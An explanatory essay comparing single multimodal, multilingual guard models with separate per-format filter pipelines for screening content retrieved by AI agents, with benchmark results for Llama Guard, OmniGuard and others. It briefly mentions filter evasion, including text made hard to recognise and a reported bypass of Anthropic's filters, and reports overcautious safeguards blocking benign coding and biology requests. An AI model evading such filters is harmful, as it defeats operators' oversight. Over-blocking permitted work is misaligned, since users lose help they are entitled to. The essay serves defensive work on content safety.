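# One multimodal, multilingual guard model or separate filters for each format and language

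## What a content filter does, and the designs being compared

A content filter is software that checks material going into or out of an AI model and determines what happens to it. Many filters check conversations, both what a user types and what the model answers. But AI models now also search the web, open files and call other programs, and they read whatever these tools return. Some of this material may be hazardous, meaning that it breaks a written policy on, say, violence or self-harm, and whoever runs the model may want to catch it before the model reads it. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025) study systems that search, read and draft long reports over many rounds. They give a reason to catch hazardous material early, since one bad source can spread through the later rounds into the finished text.

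Web content comes in many languages and in several formats, or "modalities": text, images, audio and video. A filter that reads only English text will miss much of it. An operator can add a specialised filter for each format and language, or look for one model that reads them all. Prompt injection, an attack in which retrieved pages can carry hidden instructions meant to hijack the model, is a separate problem with its own detectors.

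### From search result to context

Suppose an assistant's search tool returns a link to a web page in Hindi, with only a title and perhaps a line of summary. The page contains a long text, a scanned page from a printed book, and an embedded recording of a talk. A second tool fetches the page, strips out the layout code and returns the text. The scan and the recording arrive as separate files, if the tool fetches them at all.

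The filter runs at this point, before any of the content reaches the main model, the one that will read and use it. The surrounding software then adds whatever the filter lets through to the main model's context, the input from which the model produces its next output. From then on, the page can influence every later step.

The filter can pass the item unchanged. It can block it, so that the main model receives nothing or only a note that something is missing. It can also redact the offending part and pass the rest, or escalate the item to a slower, more capable model or to a person. Redaction is easy with a paragraph of Hindi text but harder with the scan and the talk, because the system has to find the right region of the picture or the right seconds of the recording. If it can't, it has to drop the whole file.

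DeepResearchGuard, the system that Huang and colleagues built, uses most of these options. Its guards grade the user's question, the research plan and the drafted report for severity from 1 to 3. A guard stops the work at 3, and at 1 or 2 it edits the text and lets the work continue. When a guard's confidence falls below a set level (0.5, 0.7 or 0.8, depending on how cautiously the system is set to run), it asks the user to confirm or change the verdict. A guard also checks the address, title and content of each retrieved reference. A reference that fails receives the lowest quality score and a "malicious" tag but still goes to the model that writes the report, so the protection depends on how well that model responds to the warning.

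A filter on the user's message does not check the Hindi page. Microsoft's Foundry platform offers four checkpoints for agents (models that act through tools): the user's input, the request an agent sends to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. The tool-response check, still a preview feature, would cover the page. It is easy to leave off because an agent's own settings entirely replace those of its underlying model. If the agent's settings include a violence control for input and output only, Foundry does not scan tool responses for violence before the agent reads them.

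### Verdicts, thresholds and error rates

A guard model is a model whose only job is to judge whether content breaks a stated policy. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, write the task as a function:

f(x | G) = (y, c, e)

Here x stands for the content and G for the policy guidelines. The guard returns a label y (safe or unsafe), the policy categories c that the content violates, and a written explanation e. Simpler filters return only a label or a score.

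When a filter returns a score, someone has to choose the threshold above which it acts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, screened prompts to one of Google's Gemini models for requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose thresholds that minimised a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms on ordinary, unrelated traffic. A general model that answers only "harmful" or "harmless" has no threshold to adjust, so its operator can change the balance between misses and false alarms only by rewording the instructions or changing the model.

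Four measures describe how well a filter performs at a given threshold. In an example with 1,000 retrieved items, 20 violate the policy. The filter catches 18 of them and raises 30 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Acceptable | 30 | 950 | 980 |
| Total | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of violating items that the filter catches: 18 of 20, or 90%. (Some papers give the false-negative rate instead, which is 100% minus recall.) The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the filter wrongly flags: 30 of 980, about 3.1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that truly violate the policy, and here it is 18 of 48, only 37.5%. Most of what this filter blocks is harmless, even though it catches nearly everything it should. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which sits closer to the lower of the two:

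F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.375 × 0.9 / 1.275 ≈ 0.53, or 53 out of 100.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, comes to 96.8%. A filter that passed everything would score 98%.

Precision is low here mainly because violations are rare. If half of the 1,000 test items violated the policy, the same filter, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would catch 450 violating items and raise about 15 false alarms. Its precision would be near 97% and its F1 would be 93. An F1 score from a benchmark with many harmful items is therefore of little use for predicting what share of flags will be correct on live traffic.

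Violations on live traffic can be much rarer than one in fifty. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with the GPT-5.6 Sol model would break the company's harassment policy. The forecast covers the model's own answers in chat, and the rate for web pages could be quite different. At the forecast rate, the filter above would raise about 3,000 false alarms for every eight violations it caught.

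Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" on the filters around its Fable 5 model: they block some cybersecurity requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. After outside researchers found a way around the filters, Anthropic trained a new classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. Fable 5's safeguards were also switching users to a less capable model after biology questions, many of them everyday ones about health or coursework. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests.

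Both cases concern users' requests, and users notice when their requests fail. If a filter wrongly blocks the Hindi page, however, the assistant may answer from poorer sources without anyone noticing.

### Four designs

A filter pipeline is a set of specialised filters and converters, each handling one format or language, whose outputs the system combines. For the Hindi page, text recognition would extract the text from the scan, speech recognition would transcribe the talk, a translator might put everything into English, and a text filter would classify the results. Each step could introduce new errors.

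A unified guard is a single model that takes several formats and languages directly, without converting them to English text. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained such a model to screen text, images, video and audio. They argue that transcription loses tone of voice, urgency and background sound.

A main-model judge is the main model, or another general model of similar ability, that assesses the retrieved item against a policy included in its instructions. Anthropic uses a similar design in its own enforcement, where the classifiers are Claude models prompted or fine-tuned for the task.

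A cascade checks every item with a first filter that uses little compute and sends only suspicious items to one that uses more. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the first filter's score. The system allows items that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a Gemini model, which classifies them.

Real systems mix these designs. The first stage in Kramár and colleagues' cascade is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical state instead of its written answer. The probe adds little computation because the model computes that state anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) likewise combines a probe on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with separate classifier models. OpenAI runs activation classifiers on two of its GPT-5.6 models while they write. When a classifier flags possible harm, the system stops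 showing text to the user and a separate check examines the content. If that check confirms a violation, the system ends the answer.

Other combinations resemble a pipeline. *guardscope* (2026), a study of the controls around AI agents, describes LlamaFirewall, which combines a detector for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, a check that the agent is still pursuing its stated goal, and a scanner for insecure code. The study also lists Presidio, which finds and redacts sensitive content in the data passing to and from tools. For the Hindi page, an operator could run a unified guard first and send its doubtful cases to the main model.

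The obvious comparison is accuracy on each format, since a filter that works well on typed Hindi may do badly on the scan or the talk. Gaps, which are harder to see, are kinds of content that pass because no filter in the system can assess them, such as recordings in a system with no audio filter. Some content also escapes filters that each work properly. The *OMNIGUARD* paper gives the example of the words "I want to fly" beside a photograph of a person on a rooftop. Each part is harmless alone, but together they suggest suicidal intent. Catching such a joint-risk item requires a filter that processes both parts together.

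The designs also differ in language coverage, since a filter can judge Hindi text directly or rely on a translation. Cost and delay matter more in retrieval than in chat, because one question may bring in dozens of pages and the main model waits for each verdict. Policies, attacks and main models also change, so filters need updating, and some designs take more work to update than others.

### What the benchmarks contain

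Most published evidence on these points comes from material unlike the Hindi page. GuardReasoner-Omni was tested on 32 benchmarks, 24 of prompts and 8 of model responses, covering chat prompts and answers, single images, video clips and spoken requests. The 15 benchmarks used in *OMNIGUARD* are similar. One of its two audio-only sets consists of written chat prompts read aloud by a speech synthesiser, and the other is the English part of a larger collection. Neither suite includes retrieved web pages, and a long technical document differs from a chat prompt in ways that affect filtering.

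Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones. The simplest kind of probe scores every token (a word or piece of a word) and takes the average, so a harmful passage of 100 tokens in a 10,000-token page contributes only 1% of the scores. They instead used the highest score from a single token or short window, so that surrounding harmless text could not dilute it. Training directly on long inputs gave similar results but raised training costs more than tenfold.

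Harmless documents can also change a guard's correct verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guards on 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages attached. The verdict on the question changed in about 11% of cases on average, ranging from 3% for the steadiest guard to 24% for Llama Guard 4, and 72% of the changes turned a right verdict into a wrong one. When the guards judged a model's answer, about 8% of verdicts changed. A single passage was enough to cause most of this effect. The experiment measures how stable the guards' verdicts on questions and answers are, but not how well the guards would screen the documents themselves.

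The DeepResearchGuard experiments come closer, because the guard did examine references from web searches, though it did poorly. Of the five underlying models that Huang and colleagues tried, GPT-5 had the best detection rates for malicious references, 35% and 33% on two ways of counting. (The paper's text lists GPT-4o as the best, at 29% and 26%, but its table puts GPT-5 higher.) With o4-mini as the underlying model, adding the reference check to the checks on the question and the plan raised the share of harmful cases that the system handled safely from 48.4% to 50.1%, whereas the check on the question had raised it by almost 13 points. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the reference check, because the benchmark's 828 test cases put the harm in the user's question, so the check on the question had the first chance to catch nearly all of it.

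## The case for separate filters for each format and language

Supporters of filter pipelines argue that each part can be the best of its kind, whoever makes it. They add that engineers can test each part alone on the material it will handle, replace it without changing the rest, and trace a mistake to the part that made it.

OpenAI provided some support for the "best of its kind" claim while promoting an alternative. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled samples could still outperform the model, and its reasoning could take a lot of time and computing power. The comparison is more than a year old and concerns one family of guards, so newer models may have narrowed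 the gap.

### The Hindi page in a pipeline

The system first has to identify which parts of the Hindi page are text, scans and recordings. It checks the file types, preferably from the contents, since a ".pdf" file may hold text or only a picture of text. Then it detects the language, which is easy for long passages of Hindi in its own script but harder for a short caption, or for Hindi typed in Latin letters with English words mixed in. A wrong guess sends the item to the wrong filter. For example, a text filter that receives a picture of text may detect no text and let it through.

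Converters then turn everything into English text, and each one discards something.

| Converter | What it does to the Hindi page | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Text recognition | Reads the characters in the scan | Layout, drawings without words |
| Speech recognition | Writes out the talk | Tone of voice, pauses, background sound |
| Translation | Puts all the Hindi text into English | Wordplay, slang and coded terms with no English equivalent |

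The information lost in converting content to text is often unimportant, as with a recipe. But if text recognition reads straight across a two-column page, it mixes two unrelated passages. A table of quantities can become a string of numbers with no indication of what they measure, and a diagram without labels produces no text at all. In a talk, a sentence has the same transcript whether the speaker is sarcastic or sincere.

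A text classifier scores the three English texts. An image classifier scores the scan as a picture, along with any photographs on the page, so it covers part of what text recognition left out.

Operators have to check which harms a classifier can assess in which format. OpenAI's general moderation model accepts text and images but not audio, and OpenAI lists seven of its 13 harm categories as text-only. One of them, "illicit", covers instructions for breaking the law. If an operator sends a scanned page without accompanying text, the model returns a score of 0 for "illicit" whatever is printed on it, so the operator needs to run text recognition on the page first.

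That 0 means that the model made no assessment, but an operator could easily mistake it for a clean result. The operator can check this in the full response, which lists the formats on which the model based each category's score. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, includes a sample result for a frame from a war film. The frame scores 0.86 for violence, and the list of formats for "illicit" is empty.

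Developers using OpenAI's API can request moderation scores together with a model's answer, and these scores cover tool outputs in the conversation, such as a web page. But by the time the scores arrive, the main model has already processed the page and generated its answer. To block the page before the main model processes it, the developer has to send it to the moderation model in a separate request.

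The last step is to combine the verdicts. The simplest rule blocks an item if any one filter flags it. This suits specialised filters, because often only one of them can assess a given format. If two filters had to flag an item before it was blocked, a violating talk would pass whenever the rest of the page was harmless. The rule also has to cover cases where a filter gives no verdict. OpenAI's interface can return an error instead of scores, and a pipeline that treats the error as a pass stops protecting the main model whenever the service fails.

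### How the errors add up

An example with made-up numbers shows how conversion affects recall. Suppose that text recognition keeps the meaning of 92% of violating scans, and that a text filter for Hindi catches 90% of violating texts. If the filter catches none of the scans whose meaning is lost, then:

recall on scans ≈ 0.92 × 0.90 ≈ 0.83

If the text filter reads only English, the scan also needs translation. With a translator that keeps the meaning 92% of the time, recall falls to 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.90, or about 0.76.

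Multiplying the figures assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that the scans text recognition ruins are no easier or harder for the text filter than the others. The errors may well overlap. For example, out of 100 violating Hindi scans, text recognition might ruin eight, and the text filter might miss ten even with perfect transcripts. If all eight are among the ten, the pipeline misses ten scans and recall is 90%. If none are, it misses 18 and recall is 82%.

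The estimate of 83% is therefore close to the worst case if conversion either keeps the meaning or destroys it. Real converters often preserve only part of the meaning. Text recognition may leave a page readable to a person but misspell the few technical terms the filter depends on, and recall can then fall below 82%. Someone trying to evade the filter can also deliberately make text hard to recognise.

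False alarms build up differently. Suppose that any of k filters may block an item, and that each wrongly flags a share f of acceptable items. All k filters correctly pass an acceptable item with probability (1 − f)^k, so the system wrongly blocks a share of

1 − (1 − f)^k

If five filters each wrongly block 1% of acceptable items and their errors are independent, together they block 4.9%. A question that retrieves 40 acceptable pages would lose about two of them. The total would stay at 1% if all five filters made their mistakes on the same items, perhaps because medical vocabulary triggers them all, and would reach 5% if their mistakes never coincided. To reduce 4.9% to 1%, the operator would have to cut each filter's rate to about 0.2%, which would make the filters miss more violations.

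In practice k is the number of verdicts, which can exceed the number of filters. A page with 20 photographs gets 20 verdicts from the image classifier alone. If each verdict has a 1% chance of being a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 18%, though photographs from the same page are probably similar enough to lower this. A pipeline can limit the damage by removing one picture and passing everything else, because it has already split the page into parts.

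Recall also rises when two filters can assess the same content and either one can block it. If the image classifier alone would catch half of the violating scans, and its misses are independent of the text filter's, recall on scans rises from 83% to about 91%.

### Adding components or multiplying them

Operators can cover many languages in two ways, and the choice largely determines how much they have to maintain. They can convert everything to English, which requires converters and one text filter. For four formats and 20 languages, that is roughly 24 components (4 + 20), and each new language adds one translator. Or they can use a separate classifier for every pairing of format and language, which requires 80 classifiers (4 × 20), and each new language adds four.

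Real counts will differ. A photograph without words does not need a separate classifier for Hindi. But the sum of 24 holds only if each converter works in every language. Text recognition that handles only the Latin alphabet cannot read the Hindi scan, and if an operator needs a different text recogniser and speech recogniser for each language, the number of converters also grows with the number of languages.

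A separate classifier for each pairing of format and language avoids the losses from conversion. A Hindi speech classifier, for example, could work directly on the recording. But each classifier needs its own training data. An operator might collect tens of thousands of labelled English chat messages, the scale that OpenAI mentioned, but would struggle to find as many recorded talks in Hindi, let alone enough that break a particular policy. Converting to English lets one well-trained text filter serve every language, but loses some accuracy, depending on the translator. A mixed pipeline that converts words and classifies pictures directly is probably more realistic.

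### Lost information and readable records

Critics of pipelines, including Zhu, Liu and colleagues, object mainly that conversion loses information, since no text filter can recover what a transcript leaves out.

A supporter of pipelines can reply that people can log, search and review text. If someone complains that the system blocked the Hindi page, a reviewer who doesn't know Hindi can read the English version and find the passage the filter flagged. If the policy changes, the operator can search a year of stored transcripts for a newly banned subject and run an updated filter over them without transcribing anything again.

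The intermediate texts also help to locate faults when, for example, a scan of violating Hindi text gets through. If the recognised text is gibberish, text recognition failed. If the Hindi is correct but the English translation has lost the violating meaning, translation failed. If the English is clear, the text filter missed the violation. A single model that goes straight from input to verdict produces no intermediate texts to check.

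This is a good argument about accountability, but it doesn't make up for the lost recall. A reviewer who sees only the transcript can't hear the speaker's tone either, so the operator has to keep the recording too. An operator with a unified guard could also run speech recognition separately, just to keep a searchable record.

Some specialised filters also leave little to review. Hive, a content-moderation company, offers a classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that it developed with the child-safety organisation Thorn. Hive's *CSAM Detection* explains that the system turns an image or video into an embedding (here, a list of numbers between 0 and 1), permanently deletes the original and classifies the embedding. Hive does this to avoid storing illegal material, but a reviewer cannot read the numbers as they would a transcript.

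### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

When the harm is in the picture itself, converting it to text helps little, so a pipeline needs a filter that judges images directly. In November, OpenAI (2026) released one for CSAM, along with a model card, a document that describes how developers built and tested a model. The classifier estimates whether an image is CSAM, and a separate signal indicates whether AI may have generated it. Access is free for approved organisations. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), these organisations must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US reporting hub. ROOST makes free online-safety tools and connected one of them, Coop, to the classifier for the classifier's launch.

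This is a separate model largely because of the data it needs. Possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in most of the world, so a developer can't just add them to an ordinary training set. Working with NCMEC allowed OpenAI to train and test the classifier on access-controlled material from past cases, according to *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's general moderation model has a category for sexual content involving minors, but it covers only text. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* warns developers that the general model is no substitute for dedicated detection, and the company's moderation guide tells them not to send suspected CSAM to that model.

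OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new one would give reviewers 48% fewer flagged images to check while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). A flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse, as expected when about the same number of abusive images is found among 52% as many flags (1/0.52 ≈ 1.9).

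That large improvement came from changing one part, which supports the claim that an operator can upgrade a pipeline piece by piece. But the comparison is with OpenAI's older tool, not a unified guard. These figures also don't measure the classifier's recall, because they leave out the abusive images that both tools missed.

Early users of the classifier measured its performance in other ways. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image-generating models, confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At the video-making service invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The fal and invideo AI figures are not directly comparable, because one counts confirmed images among the most confident flags and the other counts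 bans, and violations may be more common on one service than on the other. ROOST notes that the model card explains why precision on a held-out test set (examples kept back from training) can differ greatly from precision on live traffic.

The card's weakest results show that the classifier protects some groups of children less well than others. Its main signal detected about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, so it missed images of Black children two and a half to four times as often. Rodriguez and colleagues call this a serious concern if the test images resemble real cases, and they expect OpenAI to find the cause and show improvement. They can't tell whether competing classifiers do better, because no other developer has published a model card. The classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children,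 and OpenAI has not tested it on video.

Camille François, who co-wrote the assessment, works at ROOST, so the praise in its title isn't disinterested. The criticism, though, is specific and useful. *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, an earlier Tech Policy Press article, argued that a team can't build a proper safety net around a classifier without understanding where it fails. A developer could publish the same breakdown for a unified guard, but would have to repeat the work for every harm, format and language the guard covers.

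OpenAI advises developers to use an image classifier as one of several layers. In many systems, hash matching comes before the classifier. It compares a digital fingerprint of each file with the fingerprints of known abuse images, and it works even after someone resizes or compresses the file. It can't recognise new images, so the classifier is used to detect those. OpenAI also suggests checks on text and keywords, lists of blocked web addresses, and human review of the highest-confidence or most serious flags. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes the company's own use of hash matching for known images and Thorn's classifier for new ones. *Our Approach to Child Safety*, from the AI video company Runway, describes a similar arrangement, with additional AI classifiers that look for attempts to create sexual content involving children.

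Coop provides the tools needed after detection: queues for human reviewers, rules for automatic enforcement, appeals, and reporting to NCMEC. It already worked with hash matching and Google's classifier for abuse images. ROOST says new detectors fit into the same workflow, so a team can add OpenAI's classifier without rebuilding its review system.

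## The case for one model that reads every format and language

A pipeline needs a separate filter, with its own training data, for each format it judges directly. Supporters of a unified guard regard much of this as duplicated work, because a threat is the same whether someone types it in Hindi, prints it in a book or speaks it in a recorded talk. If a model represents all three by their meaning, a classifier that has learned to recognise threats in typed text should also recognise them in scanned pages and recordings, with few or no labelled examples of either.

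The claim holds better for some harms than for others. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *ProGuard* that malicious deception appears mainly in text and sexual exposure mainly in pictures. A guard trained only on text about nudity may misjudge which photographs a policy prohibits. Only experiments can show how much of what a guard learns in one format carries over to another.

### From pixels and sound to a verdict

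Most unified guards are built from a general language model that already accepts several formats. The model works on vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token. For text, it looks the vectors up in a table. Pictures and sound first go through an encoder, a separate network that turns pixels or sound waves into vectors describing their content. A projection layer then converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The model can then process a patch of the scan, a moment of the talk and a Hindi word together as items in one sequence.

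Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes how Llama Guard 4, the company's guard for text and images, takes in the policy, the conversation and any pictures as one sequence. The software cuts a picture into tiles of 336 by 336 pixels, adds a shrunken copy of the whole picture, and places the resulting tokens in the conversation. The prompt states the policy in ordinary text as a numbered list of harm categories, which an operator can rewrite without retraining the model. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, gives the numbers of the violated categories.

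Developers vary the list of categories during training to keep a guard from memorising it. In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) shuffled the category numbers and dropped random categories that an example did not violate. Yu and colleagues sometimes removed the violated category as well, then rewarded their guard for detecting that no listed category fitted and for proposing a name for the missing one.

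The Hindi page doesn't fit Llama Guard 4's prompt very well. The prompt allows for two speakers, a user and an agent, so an operator would have to submit the page as a user's message. Meta's standard categories describe what "AI models should not create", which suits a chatbot's answers better than a document someone else wrote. The operator would probably need to rewrite those categories.

### Reading a score from "yes" and "no"

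A one-word answer can also provide a score, if the operator has access to the model's internal numbers. Before producing a word, a language model assigns every possible next token a raw value called a logit. Suppose that a guard has to answer whether the Hindi page breaks a policy on violence, and that it assigns 2.1 to "yes" and 0.4 to "no". The softmax function turns these logits into shares that add up to 1:

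score = e^2.1 / (e^2.1 + e^0.4) = 8.17 / (8.17 + 1.49) ≈ 0.85

Only the difference between the logits matters, so 5.1 and 3.4 would give the same score. The system would block the page at a threshold of 0.8 and let it through at 0.9. A score of 0.85 means that 85% of such pages break the policy only if the developer has checked the scores against labelled examples and adjusted them.

*ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which describes an image guard from Google, adds two constants to this calculation. The first is a temperature that divides both values before the exponentials, so a temperature of 2 would lower the score above from 0.85 to 0.70. The second pulls every score towards 0.5. ShieldGemma 2 checks one policy per request, so an operator can set a different threshold for each policy. The picture stays the same across these requests, so the system can store most of the computation and reuse it.

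Other guards write out their reasoning before giving a label. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the model receives an instruction, a policy and the content, and can return a rationale along with a label and its probability. A reviewer can read the rationale, but the probability depends on it. Once the model has written a paragraph arguing that a page is dangerous, it is almost certain to answer "yes". Scores may then bunch up near 0 and 1, so moving the threshold would change few decisions.

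### From text to four formats

Meta's first Llama Guard, from 2023, accepted only text. Llama Guard 3 Vision, released in November 2024, also accepts one image per prompt. Its training data included 22,500 prompts with images and 40,034 examples that also contained a model's response. Chi and colleagues also reused text from the older guard's training set, paired with dummy images. In Meta's own test, the guard caught 92% of harmful responses but only 62% of harmful prompts. Chi and colleagues attribute the lower rate for prompts to ambiguity. If a user asks "how do I buy this" with a photo of several objects, the right verdict depends on which object the user means.

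Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, accepts several images at once. Meta made it by cutting down a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, and training the result on about three text-only examples for every example with images. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* reproduces its test results, which vary a good deal.

| Content judged by Llama Guard 4 | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% |
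| Text in seven other languages, including Hindi | 43% | 3% |
| Text with one image | 41% | 9% |
| Text with several images | 61% | 9% |

The gap between languages may partly reflect thresholds, because the guard also raises far fewer false alarms outside English. That explanation works less well for single images, where recall is 28 points lower than for English text but the false-positive rate is nearly the same. Yu and colleagues attribute such weaknesses to training data skewed towards text. For their own guard, they assembled nearly equal numbers of texts (29,070), images (27,954) and text-image pairs (30,000).

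A guard that accepts images may be unable to judge an image without text. Meta says that Llama Guard 4 is not designed to do so, and that it works best when the accompanying text is in English. When Zhu, Wen and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 Vision three sets of standalone images, it labelled every one safe. An operator who sent it only the scan from the Hindi page, without any text, might think the scan had been properly checked when it had not.

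NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model* describes a smaller guard, released in March 2026 and built on Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. It accepts text and at most one image per request, but not audio or video, and supports nine languages, including Hindi. It could judge the Hindi page's text and scan but not the talk, and a page with 20 photographs would take 20 requests. NVIDIA trained it on about 86,000 samples. The human-written prompts were all in English, and Google Translate produced the versions in other languages.

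NVIDIA's false-alarm figures are especially relevant to retrieval because one test set, DocVQA, consists of questions about document images. The guard wrongly flagged 5.8% of these, compared with 2.3% of a set of college-level questions with pictures and 0.1% of a set of science diagrams. Resolution may also be a problem for scans. The guard resizes every image to 896 by 896 pixels, so the lowercase letters on a full page of 10-point print are only about five pixels high, and Hindi vowel marks would be even smaller.

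NVIDIA has since withdrawn support for the hosted version, according to its *nemotron-3-content-safety* page. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes the successor, which adds Dutch, Italian and Korean, accepts an operator's own written policy, and can reason before giving a verdict. In NVIDIA's tests of nine custom policies, the average score was about 85 with or without reasoning, though reasoning raised the score on a game developer's policy from 72 to 83 and lowered the score on a film producer's from 86 to 73.

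Guards that also accept video and audio are newer. OmniGuard appeared in December 2025 and Zhu, Liu and colleagues' GuardReasoner-Omni two months later.

### OmniGuard

Zhu, Wen and colleagues built OmniGuard in two sizes, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, from Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model that takes in text, images, video and audio. (An unrelated system from the EMNLP 2025 conference has the same name.) They report more than 210,000 training samples, although the sources they list add up to nearly 250,000. By that list, about 60% of the samples are text, only 6% are standalone images, and fewer than 1% combine text with an image.

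Each sample has a safety label and, if it is unsafe, the categories it violates. Larger "teacher" models were shown each sample's label and then wrote a critique explaining why it was correct. The team used gpt-oss-120b for text, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters for anything visual, and Kimi-Audio for sound. OmniGuard learned to reproduce the label, the categories and the critique together, a method called distillation.

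The team also trained a version on labels alone to find out whether the critiques helped. The table gives average F1 scores for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Format | Before guard training | Labels only | Labels and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66.6 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| Images | 56.3 | 74.0 | 75.2 |
| Video | 66.5 | 79.8 | 81.4 |
| Audio | 54.8 | 63.7 | 65.8 |

The labels added 9 to 18 points, and critiques added one or two more. In the paper's main results, the larger model scores 74.9 on images and the smaller one 75.2, so critiques may have added less than a point there. In the teachers' template, the verdict comes before the explanation. If OmniGuard writes in the same order, the explanation can't influence the verdict, and any benefit must come from what the model learned during training.

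These scores cover 12 of the paper's 15 benchmarks. OmniGuard did about as well as general models more than 30 times its size. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 models scored 77.1 on text and 75.2 on images. OmniGuard's image scores may be too high, because the paper lists exactly as many test images as training images for each of the three image sets (8,109, 1,999 and 4,571). This could be a copying error, or it could mean that the model was tested on its training images. The audio scores also vary widely around their average. OmniGuard-7B scored 87.8 on written prompts read aloud by a speech synthesiser but 43.7 on MuTox, a set of speech clips labelled for toxicity, which is closer to the Hindi talk.

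The other three benchmarks pair text with an image, a video or a recording. Zhu and colleagues found that training on labels alone made the model less accurate than the untrained base on the video and audio benchmarks, while training with critiques improved accuracy on all three. This is the paper's best evidence for the critiques. But these benchmarks contain only harmful items, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100%.

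An outside test gave a different result. In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the released OmniGuard-7B and its base model on versions of the same three benchmarks. OmniGuard caught 35% of the harmful image pairs, against 65% for the base model, and 72% of the video pairs, against 85%. It did better only on audio pairs, with 91% against 88%. But it raised far fewer false alarms on harmless images paired with instructions worded like jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), flagging 3% of them, against 45% for the base model. Wang and colleagues gave every model the same prompt instead of the one OmniGuard was trained on, which may have lowered the share of harmful content it caught.

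Unified guards are supposed to be good at judging text and images together, so another of Wang and colleagues' results is more worrying. On 150 joint-risk items, like the rooftop example in the OmniGuard paper, OmniGuard-7B caught 8%, while GuardReasoner-Omni, built on the same base model, caught 73%.

### Leaving one format out

Zhu and colleagues also ran the most direct test of the claim that a guard can learn a harm once. They trained versions of OmniGuard on three formats, tested each on the fourth, and compared the results with those of versions whose training included that format.

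| Format tested | F1, format seen in training | F1, format not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

Leaving a format out of training lowered the guard's score on that format by at most 3.4 points. Leaving out audio did not lower the audio score at all, because the "seen" average used for comparison includes a version trained without text, which did worse on the written prompts read aloud. Removing typed examples apparently made the guard worse at recognizing the same kind of content in speech, which supports the core claim.

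The paper's averages, 81.8 for seen formats and 79.4 for unseen ones, match the results for text, images and video only. With audio included, they are about 77.5 and 75.8. The 88.1 in the text row is also well above the 77.2 that the full OmniGuard-7B scored in the main experiments, and the paper doesn't explain why. The two columns can be compared with each other, but not safely with scores from elsewhere in the paper.

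The experiment shows transfer within a base model that can already process all four formats. Before any guard training, Qwen2.5-Omni had learned to connect words with pictures, video and sound, so a typed threat and a spoken one presumably already had similar internal representations. Guard training then only had to teach the model which meanings to flag. A guard whose base model can't process sound couldn't assess the Hindi talk, even if it had learned to recognise many written threats.

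The unseen formats were also fairly similar to the seen ones. A video is a series of images, and the team never left out images and video together. The spoken prompts were text read aloud. A harder experiment would remove every visual example from training and then test the guard on harms that people usually show rather than describe.

In a partial check, Wang and colleagues trained guards on 9,426 samples of text, images and audio, with no video, and tested them on harmful videos without accompanying text. Recall rose from 13% to 46% for a guard built on Qwen3-Omni-30B, and from 15% to 51% for one built on MiniCPM-o-4.5. Some of the gain may have come from flagging more videos overall, since false alarms on harmless videos with jailbreak-like instructions rose from 16% to 37% for the first guard and from 12% to 74% for the second. But false alarms stayed below 3% on ordinary questions about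 videos, so the guards weren't flagging video indiscriminately.

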